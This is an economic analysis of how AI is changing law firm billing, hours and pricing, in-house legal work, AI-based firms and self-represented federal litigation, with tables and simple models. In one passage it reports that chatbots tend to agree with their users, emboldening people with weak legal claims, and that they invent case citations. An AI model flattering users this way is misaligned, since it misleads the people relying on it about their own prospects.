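Associates' hours rose solidly in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute, though they should have fallen if AI were taking junior work. Hours rose even more for non-equity partners, who have the title but don't own a share of the firm. Equity partners, who own the firm, worked fewer hours than a year earlier.

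*Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (Miranda, 2026) reports that associate leverage, the ratio of associates' hours to partners' hours, reached 1.55 at the end of 2025. This was a 17-year record, above the peak during the 2008 financial crisis, and layoffs did not contribute to the rise this time.

This counts somewhat against the view that the losses fall on juniors, but it fits the incentives of hourly billing. A partner who replaces associates with AI but keeps the old hourly rates loses money, as in the earlier example of the four-associate team. Partners therefore have a reason to keep their associates busy, and judging by the figures, many have.

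But "associate" covers everyone from a new graduate to someone eight years out of law school. Experienced associates could be taking all the extra hours while firms hire fewer beginners, as the largest firms did in 2025. Equity partners' hours may also have fallen partly because firms promoted more people to non-equity partner instead, which put their hours in that category.

Lawyers who are neither partners nor associates also worked fewer hours. This group probably includes the salaried lawyers who review documents at some firms, whose work looks the easiest to automate. It probably also includes senior advisers, so the fall could have several causes.

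### The contraction that didn't come

In January 2026 Thomson Reuters forecast that growth in hours would slow sharply and that hours would be falling by the middle of the year. Its quarterly forecasts from late 2025 to the end of 2026 ranged from growth of 2.4% to a fall of 0.7%.

Hours exceeded the top of that range in both the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. By August, the Thomson Reuters Institute was describing 2026 as on pace to be the strongest year since 2021, which would require growth above the 2.8% of 2024. A downturn could still come, but the one forecast for mid-2026 had not arrived by the end of June, and the four practices that Zhang and colleagues follow show no sign of one over the summer.

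The forecast's failure is weak evidence about AI, because Thomson Reuters based the forecast on economic conditions. It also pointed to interviews with corporate clients, in which the balance between those planning to spend more on lawyers and those planning to spend less had fallen close to its pandemic low. The clients may have meant what they said, but trade disputes and new regulation kept giving them reasons to consult lawyers. Thomson Reuters had itself noted that demand might survive a recession, because in 2025 it came from political instability, whereas the booms of 2007 and 2021 had rested on cheap credit and government stimulus.

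### Time that nobody was paying for

A firm that bills by the hour can save some time without losing money, because it never collects the full value of the hours its lawyers record. Partners cut time from a bill when a task took too long, and clients dispute some of what remains. According to Thomson Reuters, firms collect 85.6% of the value of the hours associates record, the lowest realization rate of any rank.

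Suppose an associate spends ten hours on a memo, billed at $600 an hour. The effect of AI software on the firm's income depends on which hours it removes.

| | Hours recorded | Value at $600 | Firm collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | $6,000 | $5,136 |
| AI removes 1.44 hours that the firm would have written off | 8.56 | $5,136 | $5,136 |
| AI removes 1.44 hours, and the firm still collects 85.6% of the rest | 8.56 | $5,136 | $4,396 |
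| AI removes 4 hours, and the client pays for all the rest | 6 | $3,600 | $3,600 |

In the second row, the client pays the same and the associate has almost an hour and a half to spend on something else. Thomson Reuters calls this a buffer and gives it as one reason firms keep hiring while they buy AI.

The buffer covers at most 14.4% of an associate's recorded time, and probably less, because some write-offs have nothing to do with slow work, such as when a client is short of money. It could easily absorb the savings that legal workers report, around 3.5% of their hours, but not the 20% or 30% of the time on a task that law students often saved in the trials.

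The average partner also writes down 300 hours of personal time a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *The AI driven future 2025* (2025). About 67 of those hours, worth $33,550 at $500 an hour, go on correcting associates' work. If AI gives associates better first drafts, partners get some of that time back without losing fees, but they could lose more time if the drafts read well and contain mistakes that are hard to spot. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to law firms, so it has an interest in the first outcome.

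If firms were using AI mainly to cut unpaid time, recorded hours would grow more slowly and realization would rise. There is little sign of either. Growth in hours has been well above its long-run average, and Thomson Reuters says realization fluctuated occasionally in 2025. Across all ranks, firms collected 90.3% of the value of their work at agreed rates. Saving time needn't hurt a firm if the time saved was unpaid, but it is unclear whether firms have made much use of this.

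### Revenue up 13% on nearly flat hours

Am Law 100 firms increased their revenue by 13.0% in 2025, while their hours barely grew. Zhang and colleagues estimate that hours grew by 0.1%, based on the 50 of these firms in Thomson Reuters' data. That figure may cover only October and November, but Thomson Reuters also says that the top firms only just "crawl[ed] into positive territory" for the full year.

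Most of the revenue growth came from higher rates. Worked rates at these firms rose 9.3% in 2025, which would raise revenue by about the same percentage if hours stayed flat. The remaining three or four percentage points are harder to explain because the two sources differ in coverage. The revenue figure includes all 100 firms, their foreign offices and fixed-fee work.

A firm's average billing rate can rise even if no lawyer raises their rate. For example, a firm might sell 50 hours at $1,200 and 50 hours at $800, for an average of $1,000.

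| | Hours at $1,200 | Hours at $800 | Average rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Loses 20 of the cheaper hours | 50 | 30 | $1,050 | $84,000 |
| Replaces them with expensive hours | 70 | 30 | $1,080 | $108,000 |

Losing the cheaper work raises the average rate by 5% but cuts revenue by 16%, so a firm's average rate can rise while its business shrinks. This change in the mix of work explains growing revenue only if the firm also wins more of the expensive work, as in the last row.

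Something like that did happen. Thomson Reuters reports that the largest firms are concentrating on complicated deals for private equity funds, which pay very high fees, while successful partners in other fields leave for smaller firms. But to get 9.3% from the mix alone, the firm in the example would have to swap about 23 of its 100 hours in a single year, which seems far too many. The change in who does the work also lowers the average price of an hour, because an associate's hour costs less than an equity partner's. Real price increases probably account for most of the 9.3%.

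Thomson Reuters finds that clients paid less per hour for the average legal service in 2025 than in 2024, although the average firm raised its worked rates by 7.3%. The average fell because clients moved work to cheaper firms. Suppose a company buys 50 hours at $1,000 and 50 at $600, an average of $800. If both firms raise their rates by 7.3% and the company moves 20 hours from the expensive firm to the cheaper one, its average falls by 3%, to about $773.

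According to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Rates Report 2026* (2025), firms hoped AI would help them justify higher rates because they believed it would make each hour more valuable and that they could split the gain with clients. But the report found few firms making this case to clients with any confidence. Firm leaders were more worried about proving that their firms were still worth their current rates. Rates were already rising quickly before most lawyers used AI, so the increases are weak evidence that firms are charging for time the software saved.

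Most of the extra money, whatever its origin, went to partners. The average firm's profit rose 14.1% in 2025, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute, while its spending per associate rose 3.8%. Software companies received a small share. Firms spend about 4.5% of revenue on technology and knowledge management combined, so the 11.6% increase in that spending that the institute reports for the second quarter of 2026 equals about half a percent of revenue.

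### Why losing work can raise a firm's best price

Zhang and colleagues suggest how AI could raise prices at expensive firms even if it mainly helps cheaper ones. Their model has an expensive firm, a cheaper rival and two kinds of work. On the first kind, clients don't allow AI and don't care much about price. On the second, they allow AI and shop around. The expensive firm charges everyone the same price. When AI makes the rival better at the second kind of work, the expensive firm loses much of it. A larger share of its remaining work then comes from clients who don't care much about price, so it could charge more.

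If the expensive firm doesn't use AI itself, its most profitable price is

*p* = *m* + 1/*λ*

where *m* is what an hour of work costs the firm to provide and *λ* is the share of its work that it loses for each extra dollar it charges. Raising the price by $1 earns the firm $1 more on every hour it keeps. It also loses the profit, *p* − *m*, on a share *λ* of its hours. The two cancel out when *λ* × (*p* − *m*) = 1, which gives the formula. When the clients who shop around leave, the average *λ* of the remaining work falls, and the best price rises.

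In an invented example, an hour of work costs a law firm $400. Raising the hourly rate by $1 drives away 0.3% of price-sensitive work and 0.1% of other work.

| | Before the rival improves | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from clients who care little about price | 50 | 42 |
| Hours from clients who shop around | 50 | 14 |
| Average share lost per extra dollar (*λ*) | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Best price per hour | $900 | $1,067 |
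| Profit | $50,000 | about $37,600 |

In the model, the firm raises its price by almost a fifth because its remaining clients are more loyal, but it is worse off because it has fewer of them. That doesn't closely match the Am Law 100, whose profits per lawyer were 53.7% higher in 2025 than in 2019. The model can still fit if the whole market grew enough to make up for the lost work, which Zhang and colleagues allow for, but in that case the growth made the firms richer.

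The result assumes that the rival keeps its fee fixed, that clients send out the same total amount of work, and that the expensive firm doesn't adopt AI. If the expensive firm did adopt it, its costs would fall and it would keep some of the price-sensitive work, which could bring its best price back down. The model also assumes that a firm charges all clients the same price. A firm that could charge the two groups separately would have less reason to raise either price, and only the mix effect would remain.

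Zhang and colleagues also assume, as a hypothesis to be tested, that the clients who care least about price are the ones who forbid AI. This is plausible for a company in a takeover battle, which has secrets to protect and a lot at stake. But a large bank with a sophisticated legal department might insist on AI and still pay top rates for its most important cases.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that cheaper firms have more to gain from AI. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 firms' financial results with a survey by Chambers Associate, a careers guide, which sorts firms into four tiers by how well they have integrated AI. Firms in the top tier brought in an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom tier. However, the tiers reflect associates' opinions of their firm's tools, not how much of a client's work the tools do.

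The first quarter of 2026 fits the model less well. Hours grew more slowly at midsize firms than at the 200 largest, so the shift of work towards cheaper firms seems to have paused. If departing work were driving up rates at the largest firms, the pause might have slowed those increases. But the Thomson Reuters Institute found that worked rates at the Am Law 100 rose 9.8%, faster than in 2025, while growth at midsize firms slowed to 5.3%. One quarter isn't much evidence, and firms may have set their 2026 rates based on what happened in 2025.

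The available data can't show whether the model is right. They don't record which clients allowed AI on which matters, and an average rate can rise because lawyers raised their prices or because the mix of work and lawyers changed. Clients were also moving work to cheaper firms in 2022 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect. A better test would track what the same client pays lawyers of the same seniority for the same kind of job over several years.

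### Fixed fees, discounts and refusals to pay

Surveys suggest that clients want a share of the savings. Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for law firm leaders* warns that clients now expect more from firms' use of AI and that few firms are ready to deliver it. But events in 2026 have already shown that what clients tell interviewers about their legal spending can be a poor guide to what they do.

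Despite clients' complaints, more than 80% of senior in-house lawyers were not requiring outside firms to use AI, according to two surveys that Thomson Reuters cites, and most clients didn't know whether or how their firms used it.

Billing has changed less than opinions about it. Hourly arrangements still cover 90% of corporate legal spending in the United States. Thomson Reuters describes a standoff in which clients wait for firms to propose new ways of charging, and firms complain that clients convert every proposal back into hours. In the earlier example, a $6,000 brief now takes five hours instead of ten. If the firm offers it for a fixed fee of $6,000, the client's purchasing department divides the fee by five, gets $1,200 an hour and concludes that the firm has doubled its price, although the brief costs the same as it did last year.

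British firms may be moving away from hourly billing faster. LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026) reports that they charge fixed or value-based fees for a growing share of their work, and says the billable hour looks "genuinely ill" for the first time. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI*, reports that companies are adding to the pressure by using AI and their own lawyers to do the work themselves. Even so, a PwC survey found that the top 100 British firms were still growing in 2026, though the gap between the top ten and the rest was widening, according to Rose (2026), in *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms*.

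Discounts in US billing data can grow even while clients pay more. The Thomson Reuters Institute finds that the largest firms have been raising their standard rates, or list prices, faster than their worked rates, which are the rates negotiated with clients. If a firm's list price rises from $1,000 to $1,110 an hour and a client's negotiated rate rises from $900 to $988, the client's discount grows from 10% to 11%, but the firm's lawyers cost it 9.8% more. The client's general counsel could truthfully report in a survey that the firm had agreed to a bigger discount.

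Price increases on this scale would hide any savings from AI. If a firm used 3.5% fewer hours on a matter and passed the whole saving on to the client, a 7% rise in its rate would still leave the bill about 3% higher. That may be why most companies in the Association of Corporate Counsel's survey had noticed no clear savings.

There is even less evidence that clients are refusing to pay for AI-assisted hours. Widespread refusals would lower realization rates, as happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when clients began to check invoices line by line and realization stayed low for nearly a decade. Realization had not fallen on that scale by the end of 2025. LawFuel reports that large firms collected their money more slowly in the first half of 2026, but late payment doesn't show that clients are refusing to pay. Many clients can't object to AI-assisted hours because they don't know which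 hours those are. Professional rules on what lawyers may charge for work that software has shortened could matter more than clients' scrutiny of their bills.

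## Work moving in-house, to cheaper firms and to AI-based firms

Companies that think their law firms are keeping the savings from AI can move their work to in-house lawyers, a cheaper firm or a new firm built around AI. These moves have different effects on jobs. A contract may take a lawyer just as many hours at a cheaper firm, but might take only a few minutes to check at an AI-based firm.

### When it pays to do the work in-house

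Companies hire specialists partly because legal knowledge is hard to acquire and specialists use it more often. A law-firm lawyer who handles 200 equipment leases a year gets more use out of learning lease law than a manufacturer that signs ten. Specialists also need a big enough market. Garicano and Hubbard (2009), in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, found that in larger markets more US lawyers work in single-field firms, mainly in fields that involve disputes.

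Luis Garicano now argues that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and move work to their clients, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of his paper *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization*. The paper was on the programme of a September conference at Brookings (2026), a US think tank. If software can explain lease law to a manufacturer's in-house lawyer, the company has less reason to pay an outside specialist who already knows it.

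Zhang and colleagues express the choice as a formula. Suppose a company has *q* similar tasks a year, such as supplier contracts to review. An outside firm charges *p* for each one. Doing them in-house costs *c* each, plus a fixed *F* a year for keeping the capability, which covers things like training, supervision and research subscriptions. In-house work is cheaper when *q* is above

*q*\* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

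Here is the calculation for an invented company with 110 tasks a year.

| | *F* | *p* | *c* | Threshold *q*\* | In-house cost of 110 tasks | Outside cost of 110 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | 100 | $310,000 | $330,000 |
| AI makes each task cheaper for both sides | $200,000 | $2,000 | $500 | about 133 | $255,000 | $220,000 |
| AI also lowers the fixed cost | $120,000 | $2,000 | $500 | 80 | $175,000 | $220,000 |

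Before AI, the company saves $20,000 by doing the work itself. In the second row, AI has halved the company's cost per task, but the company should now send the work out because the outside price has fallen by more dollars than its own cost. The threshold falls only if *F* shrinks by a larger percentage than the gap between *p* and *c*. The gap narrows by 25% here, so *F* would have to drop below $150,000 for the threshold to fall.

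Garicano's prediction therefore depends on how much AI reduces fixed costs and on whether law firms cut their prices. So far large firms have mostly raised their rates, which favours in-house work. If *p* stayed at $3,000 while *c* fell to $500, the threshold would be 80 even if *F* did not change.

Fixed costs may be falling too. In October 2026 Microsoft added more than 20 legal skills, including contract review and drafting, to its Copilot assistant (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). It was the fourth major AI company in five months to build legal tools. A company whose staff already use Copilot might need little extra training to review its own contracts, although its law firm can buy similar software and charge less.

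The threshold applies separately to each category of work. A company could review all its supplier contracts in-house and still hire a law firm when a supplier sues.

### In-house lawyers in the employment data

If companies were taking a lot of legal work in-house, the share of lawyers they employ should be growing. Zhang and colleagues find that the in-house share of lawyers employed in the private sector rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, then hardly changed, reaching 29.0% in 2024. These figures exclude partners and the self-employed. With both included, the share rose slightly more after 2019, from 19.8% to 21.2%.

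The 29.0% figure is about three percentage points below the 2010–19 trend but two points above the flatter 2016–22 trend. The 2010–19 trend is less reliable because much of the rise came between 2013 and 2016, and the survey changed its industry codes in 2013.

Comparing employers within the same state gives a similar result. The ratio of in-house to law-firm lawyers rose by roughly 10% between 2022 and 2024, but most of that rise reversed an earlier fall during the law firms' hiring boom. In 2024 the ratio was about 4% above its 2019 level, with a margin of error of around ten percentage points.

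Zhang and colleagues also ran their comparison of 19 industries for in-house lawyers and found no clear link with AI use. A ten-percentage-point rise in AI use was associated with about 4% fewer in-house lawyers, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 20%, so this test, like the one for paralegals, could easily have missed a real shift.

The bigger problem is that the data end in 2024, before most legal workers used AI. They also count people rather than tasks. A company might take back 900 hours of contract review a year, about half of what an associate bills, and have its two existing lawyers do the work with the help of AI. The company would hire nobody, and the law firm would need half an associate less. The employment figures would show almost no movement in-house, although the work had moved.

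### AT&T's own legal unit

In January 2026, the US telecoms company AT&T launched LegalEdge, an in-house unit of roughly 38 people that uses AI on major legal matters. LawFuel reports that AT&T has moved thousands of hours of law-firm work to the unit and plans to cut its list of national law firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20.

By May, AT&T's LegalEdge unit had taken on nearly all of the company's legal research and electronic discovery (the search for relevant emails and files in a dispute), according to eDiscovery Today (2026). On some matters, it did 20% to 25% of the work that AT&T had previously sent almost entirely to law firms and legal technology providers. The unit employs paralegals and e-discovery specialists as well as lawyers, and worked on nearly 100 matters in its first six months, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T LegalEdge Handles Nearly 100 Matters in Its First Six Months*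 (2026). Its work includes drafting and preparing witnesses.

It is hard to tell how much work the law firms have lost. If "thousands of hours" means 10,000, five or six associates could bill that in a year. The 38 people in LegalEdge could work nearly 70,000 hours a year, so either the total is much larger than 10,000 or they spend most of their time on other work. Some of them may also have come from elsewhere in AT&T's legal department, in which case the unit has created fewer jobs than its size suggests.

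The shorter list of firms isn't conclusive either, because each remaining firm may get more work. If a company that spends $60 million on 30 firms cuts its spending by 20% and keeps 19 of them, the average firm's income from that client rises from $2 million to about $2.5 million. The 11 firms that lose the client may still have to lay off staff.

AT&T is also working with OpenAI on a system that would sort incoming legal requests, find relevant past work and recommend first steps. Its general counsel, David McAtee, says that "the decision making will always remain with the lawyers", according to *AT&T Partners With OpenAI to Build AI 'Knowledge Layer'* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own announcement. Law firms that have defended a company for years often remember how they settled similar cases. If AT&T's in-house lawyers could look this up in a few minutes, its outside firms would lose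 one of their advantages.

AT&T has hundreds of lawyers and other legal staff, and probably enough repeat work to pass the threshold in many categories. A company with three in-house lawyers may never reach it.

Surveys suggest that other companies have a motive to follow. LawFuel reports that 70% of in-house lawyers expect AI to make their outside firms more productive, but only 6% think most of their firms deliver this. In Britain, 68% of the top 100 firms fear that clients will automate work and rely on them less, or push for lower rates, according to the PwC survey that Rose describes. That figure combines two concerns, and only the first involves firms losing work.

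Birjandi and Zadeh (2026), in *AI Is Coming for the Economic Consulting Industry*, make a similar prediction about economic consultants, who analyse the evidence in large commercial disputes such as antitrust class actions. They expect AI to reduce demand for these consultants and shift workers to their clients' in-house units, though they say consultants and clients are both still working out how to use the technology. Law firms often hire these consultants, so some of that work could move inside law firms.

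### Cheaper law firms

The evidence that work has moved between law firms is stronger. In the Thomson Reuters data that Zhang and colleagues use, hours at midsize firms grew roughly 5% in the second half of 2025. Over the year, hours grew 1.9% at large firms as a whole and barely at all at Am Law 100 firms. Thomson Reuters describes companies sending routine and moderately complex matters to cheaper firms while still using expensive ones for other work.

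Average rates are about $1,000 an hour at top firms and $600 at other firms, so a matter that takes 100 hours at either costs $100,000 at a top firm and $60,000 at a cheaper one. Moving it to the cheaper firm saves the client 40% but doesn't reduce demand as law firms measure it, in hours worked.

A shift of work from the largest firms to midsize ones could still hurt new graduates, because midsize firms fill a larger share of their associate jobs with experienced lawyers. If midsize firms kept their 2025 mix of new graduates and experienced lawyers as they expanded, every 100 associate hires that moved to them from the largest firms would mean about 11 fewer jobs for new graduates.

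AI probably isn't the main reason work moved to cheaper firms, since the shift began before most lawyers used AI and seems to have paused in early 2026. If AI helped cheaper firms compete for work in 2025, it should have helped them at least as much in 2026, unless the largest firms caught up or the surge in complicated deals hid the effect.

In Britain, the largest and smallest of the top 100 law firms have grown faster than those in between. According to PwC's survey, the ten largest firms raised their share of the top 100's fee income from 45% to 51% in two years, at the expense of the rest of the top 50. Mergers may account for part of that increase. Firms ranked 51 to 100 grew by 9.4% on average.

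| UK firms by rank | Fees per chargeable hour |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | £509 |
| 11–25 | £381 |
| 26–50 | £308 |
| 51–100 | £264 |

Fees per hour rose by between 2.6% and 6.6% across these groups, so the firms ranked 51 to 100 must have sold roughly 3% to 7% more hours. That increase fits a move to cheaper firms, but the top ten firms' gains don't. PwC attributes the smaller firms' progress to specialising in particular sectors or types of work. Two-thirds of the firms surveyed had implemented AI, but only 8% reported making money from it.

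Companies that supply temporary document reviewers, in the United States or in lower-wage countries, may have more to lose from AI than law firms, because they have less other work to rely on if a client starts reviewing its own documents. AT&T's unit took work from legal technology providers as well as law firms, but one company is not enough to show a market-wide trend.

### Firms built around AI

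Several new law firms have organised their work around AI from the start. Crosby, a US firm, reviews commercial contracts for companies, and Garfield, an English firm, helps businesses recover small debts. Little independent evidence exists on how many lawyers these firms employ, what they charge or how much work they handle, so their claims of speed and low prices are hard to check.

Thomson Reuters reports that another AI-based firm, Paralex, sells small businesses several levels of service, from checked answers to legal questions up to contracts drafted with AI. At every level, the software records the client's details and writes the first draft, and an attorney makes the legal judgements.

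An AI-based firm makes money only if its lawyers can check drafts quickly. Suppose it charges $400 to review a contract and spends $10 on computing, and each lawyer costs it $250,000 a year and works 1,800 hours.

| Lawyer's time per contract | Contracts per lawyer per year | Cost of the lawyer's time per contract | Left from the $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3,600 | $69 | $321 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | $139 | $251 |
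| 2 hours | 900 | $278 | $112 |
| 3 hours | 600 | $417 | a loss of $27 |

The money in the last column still has to pay for software development, insurance and finding customers. An ordinary firm that spent three hours on each contract at $600 an hour would charge $1,800, so the AI-based firm can charge much less. It also loses no hourly fees when the work gets faster. But if it needs only 30 minutes per contract, it has to find six times as many contracts as the ordinary firm to keep one lawyer busy.

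The best model scored only 50% on RedlineBench, the negotiation test that Crosby helped create. If the test resembles the real work of Crosby's lawyers, they probably still have a lot to correct, though newer models may do better. Crosby also has a commercial reason to show that a model alone isn't enough.

Finding enough customers may be the harder problem. Paralex's founder, Candelmo, has learned that a low price alone doesn't bring in small businesses, and he thinks the often-quoted claim that 60% of them never use a lawyer because of cost is overstated. His account is more credible because he has an obvious interest in believing the opposite. It is also a reason to doubt the Jevons argument, which depends on small businesses becoming new customers.

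Established firms can copy the model. The most profitable of them is raising its rates while investing half a billion dollars in the expectation that its present way of working won't last, according to an essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. Firms that respond by moving into more complex work may still face competition. Roberts and Wilkins argue in the center's *From up or out to up and out* that AI-based firms, in-house lawyers and the Big Four accountancy firms already do such work.

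Only 30% of Britain's top 100 firms are worried about competitors with new business models. PwC thinks this may be a "strategic blind spot", particularly if private investors combine capital with technology. PwC has its own legal business and sells advice to law firms, so it benefits if they worry. The firms may be relaxed because they have lost little work so far. Those ranked 51 to 100 charge the least and might seem the easiest to undercut, but they grew faster than they had expected.

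## People who represent themselves with the help of AI

Some people with a legal problem now use a chatbot instead of contacting a law firm. The best evidence comes from US federal courts, where Zhang and colleagues count civil cases in which at least one side has no lawyer. Excluding prisoner petitions, the number of these cases rose from 22,234 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2022 to 41,377 in fiscal 2025.

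Before generative AI, the share of non-prisoner cases in which people represented themselves (known as "pro se" litigation) held steady at between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, even during the 2008 financial crisis.

| Fiscal year | Share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party | Change since 2022, compared with prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11.6% | |
| 2023 | 11.4% | +0.3 points |
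| 2024 | 14.5% | +1.5 points |
| 2025 | 16.8% | +6.6 points |

### Why compare with prisoners?

Zhang and colleagues compare non-prisoner cases with prisoner petitions in the same 89 federal districts to check whether the share rose for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new filing fee or a change in how clerks record cases. A fee change or a pandemic backlog should affect both groups, but few prisoners have free access to a chatbot.

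The method subtracts the change in the prisoners' share from the change in everyone else's. If the non-prisoner share in a district rises from 12% to 18% while the prisoners' share falls from 92% to 91%, the estimate for that district is seven points. Across all districts, the estimate is 6.6 points by 2025. The prisoners' share had been falling by about 0.2 points a year since well before ChatGPT, and removing that trend lowers the estimate to 5.7 points.

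Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About 90% already represent themselves, so their share has little room to rise. This is less of a concern because Zhang and colleagues also find a large increase when they use odds instead of percentages. Immigration enforcement is a harder problem. Detained immigrants filed thousands of extra petitions in 2025, mostly with lawyers, which could push the estimate up or down depending on whether detainees are counted as prisoners in court statistics.

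The method also can't account for anything that affected the public but not prisoners. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two such causes, household debt and reduced federal enforcement. In 2025 the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, so people with a grievance may have had to bring their own lawsuits.

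The debt explanation looks weaker. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), the study that Georgetown Law criticises, found that nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Debt should mainly produce more defendants without lawyers, because people who fall behind on their bills mostly get sued. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Some debtors do sue their lenders, so hardship may still explain part of the rise.

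Hard times have increased self-representation before, but by less than the recent rise of 86% in three years. Georgetown Law puts the earlier increase at 42% between 2008 and 2012, while MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* puts it at nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013.

The enforcement explanation is more serious because most of the estimated effect appeared in the same year as the cuts to enforcement. Only 1.5 points of the 6.6-point rise relative to prisoners had appeared by September 2024, before the change of administration. Still, the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% by then, so politics can't explain the whole rise. ChatGPT's average weekly users also grew from about 150 million to 490 million in the year of the cuts.

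### Civil rights suits and patent suits

If AI makes it easier to write a complaint, self-representation should rise most where writing the complaint is the main obstacle. The court records broadly fit this prediction.

| Type of case | Self-represented plaintiffs, 2010–22 average | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | +12.4 points |
| Other federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% | +10.3 points |
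| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% | +4.5 points |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% | +2.5 points |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | +0.5 points |
| Social Security | 6.4% | 4.0% | −2.4 points |

A worker who sues over discrimination has to describe what happened and connect it to a law, and a chatbot can turn a rambling account into something that looks like a complaint. A patent suit also starts with a complaint, but it then requires expert witnesses and perhaps years of argument over evidence. Representatives in Social Security appeals work for capped fees, so most claimants can get one and have less reason to draft documents themselves.

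Zhang and colleagues found no rise in filings in California's small claims courts. These courts are a useful check because lawyers can't appear for clients there and the claim is a one-page form, so AI saves little drafting.

The pattern doesn't rule out the enforcement explanation, because civil rights and consumer cases are also where people would feel the loss of federal enforcement. Geography doesn't help much to distinguish the two explanations either. Shah and Levy found that all but six states had more self-represented filings in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT. One would expect such a widespread increase from either a technology available everywhere or a change in national policy.

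### AI text in the complaints

Two studies looked for AI-written text in the documents themselves. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 1.0% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark behind Pangram's accuracy figures did not include legal text, and that AI detectors tend to flag writing by people who aren't native English speakers. But Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so legal prose alone doesn't seem to cause false positives. A bigger limitation is that the sample includes complaints written by lawyers and under-represents those written by people without a lawyer. The 18% figure is good evidence that AI text has become common in federal complaints, but it doesn't show who used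 the AI.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined 12,842 complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases, all filed by self-represented plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three traits of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Because some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that scored just as high. After this adjustment, an estimated 13.9% of freely written complaints and 4.3% of those on standard court forms were written with the help of AI.

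These shares are too small to account for the whole rise in filings. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 federal cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about 35% of the later cases are additional. Even if none of the people with AI-like complaints would have sued otherwise, they would account for less than half of the increase. The other additional plaintiffs may have used AI in ways the score doesn't detect, such as finding the right statute before writing the complaint themselves, or they may have sued for reasons unrelated to AI.

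### Better-looking complaints, more dismissals

The complaints with signs of AI look more professional. They cite a median of 6.0 legal sources per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for other recent complaints, but they do no better in court.

| Outcome of finished cases filed since ChatGPT | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the two sides had set out the dispute | 47.8% | 39.0% |
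| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The win rates are nearly useless because only 47 of the AI-flagged cases had a clear judgment, and a 6.4% win rate among those is just three wins. The dismissal gap is more reliable but may be too large. Many recent cases are still pending, and those that have finished tend to be the ones that courts dismissed quickly. AI-like complaints are newer on average, so this probably inflates their dismissal rate more than that of other complaints.

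Shah and Levy deal with the problem by following every case for 180 days. Among self-represented cases that ended in that time, dismissals rose from about 60% before ChatGPT to 63% after, and settlements from 20% to 23%. They read this as little change in the quality of cases. The two studies are broadly consistent, because if about a sixth of cases have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only a little over one point.

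Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons the AI-like complaints might fail more often. Federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, but chatbots are better at supplying citations than facts. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and chatbots tend to agree with their users, so someone with a poor claim may become more confident in it.

Some of the citations are also invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people without lawyers usually have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make up a case. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing in New York takes on the same duties as a lawyer. The paper found no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

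The tools may still be useful to the people using them despite a low success rate. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* includes the argument that policymakers should compare an imperfect tool with the help people would otherwise get, which is often none. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, though nobody knows how good those settlements were.

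### New lawsuits or lost clients

These plaintiffs reduce demand for lawyers only if they would otherwise have hired one. Cases with lawyers on every side rose by about a fifth after 2022, though not quite back to their 2019 level, and household spending on legal services hasn't fallen since 2022. Both trends suggest that not many people dropped their lawyers, though some may have done so while other clients took their place.

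Zhang and colleagues have a simple model of the choice. Someone with a claim worth *v* can hire a lawyer for a price *p* and win with probability *π*ᴸ, or spend effort worth *d* on drafting and win with a lower probability *π*ˢ. Representing oneself is the best option when *v* lies between

*d* / *π*ˢ and (*p* − *d*) / (*π*ᴸ − *π*ˢ)

Claims below that range aren't worth the effort, and claims above it are worth hiring a lawyer for. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, a person alone wins 20% of the time, and AI cuts the cost of drafting from $2,000 to $1,000.

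| Value of the claim | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | Doesn't sue | Doesn't sue |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | Doesn't sue | Sues alone |
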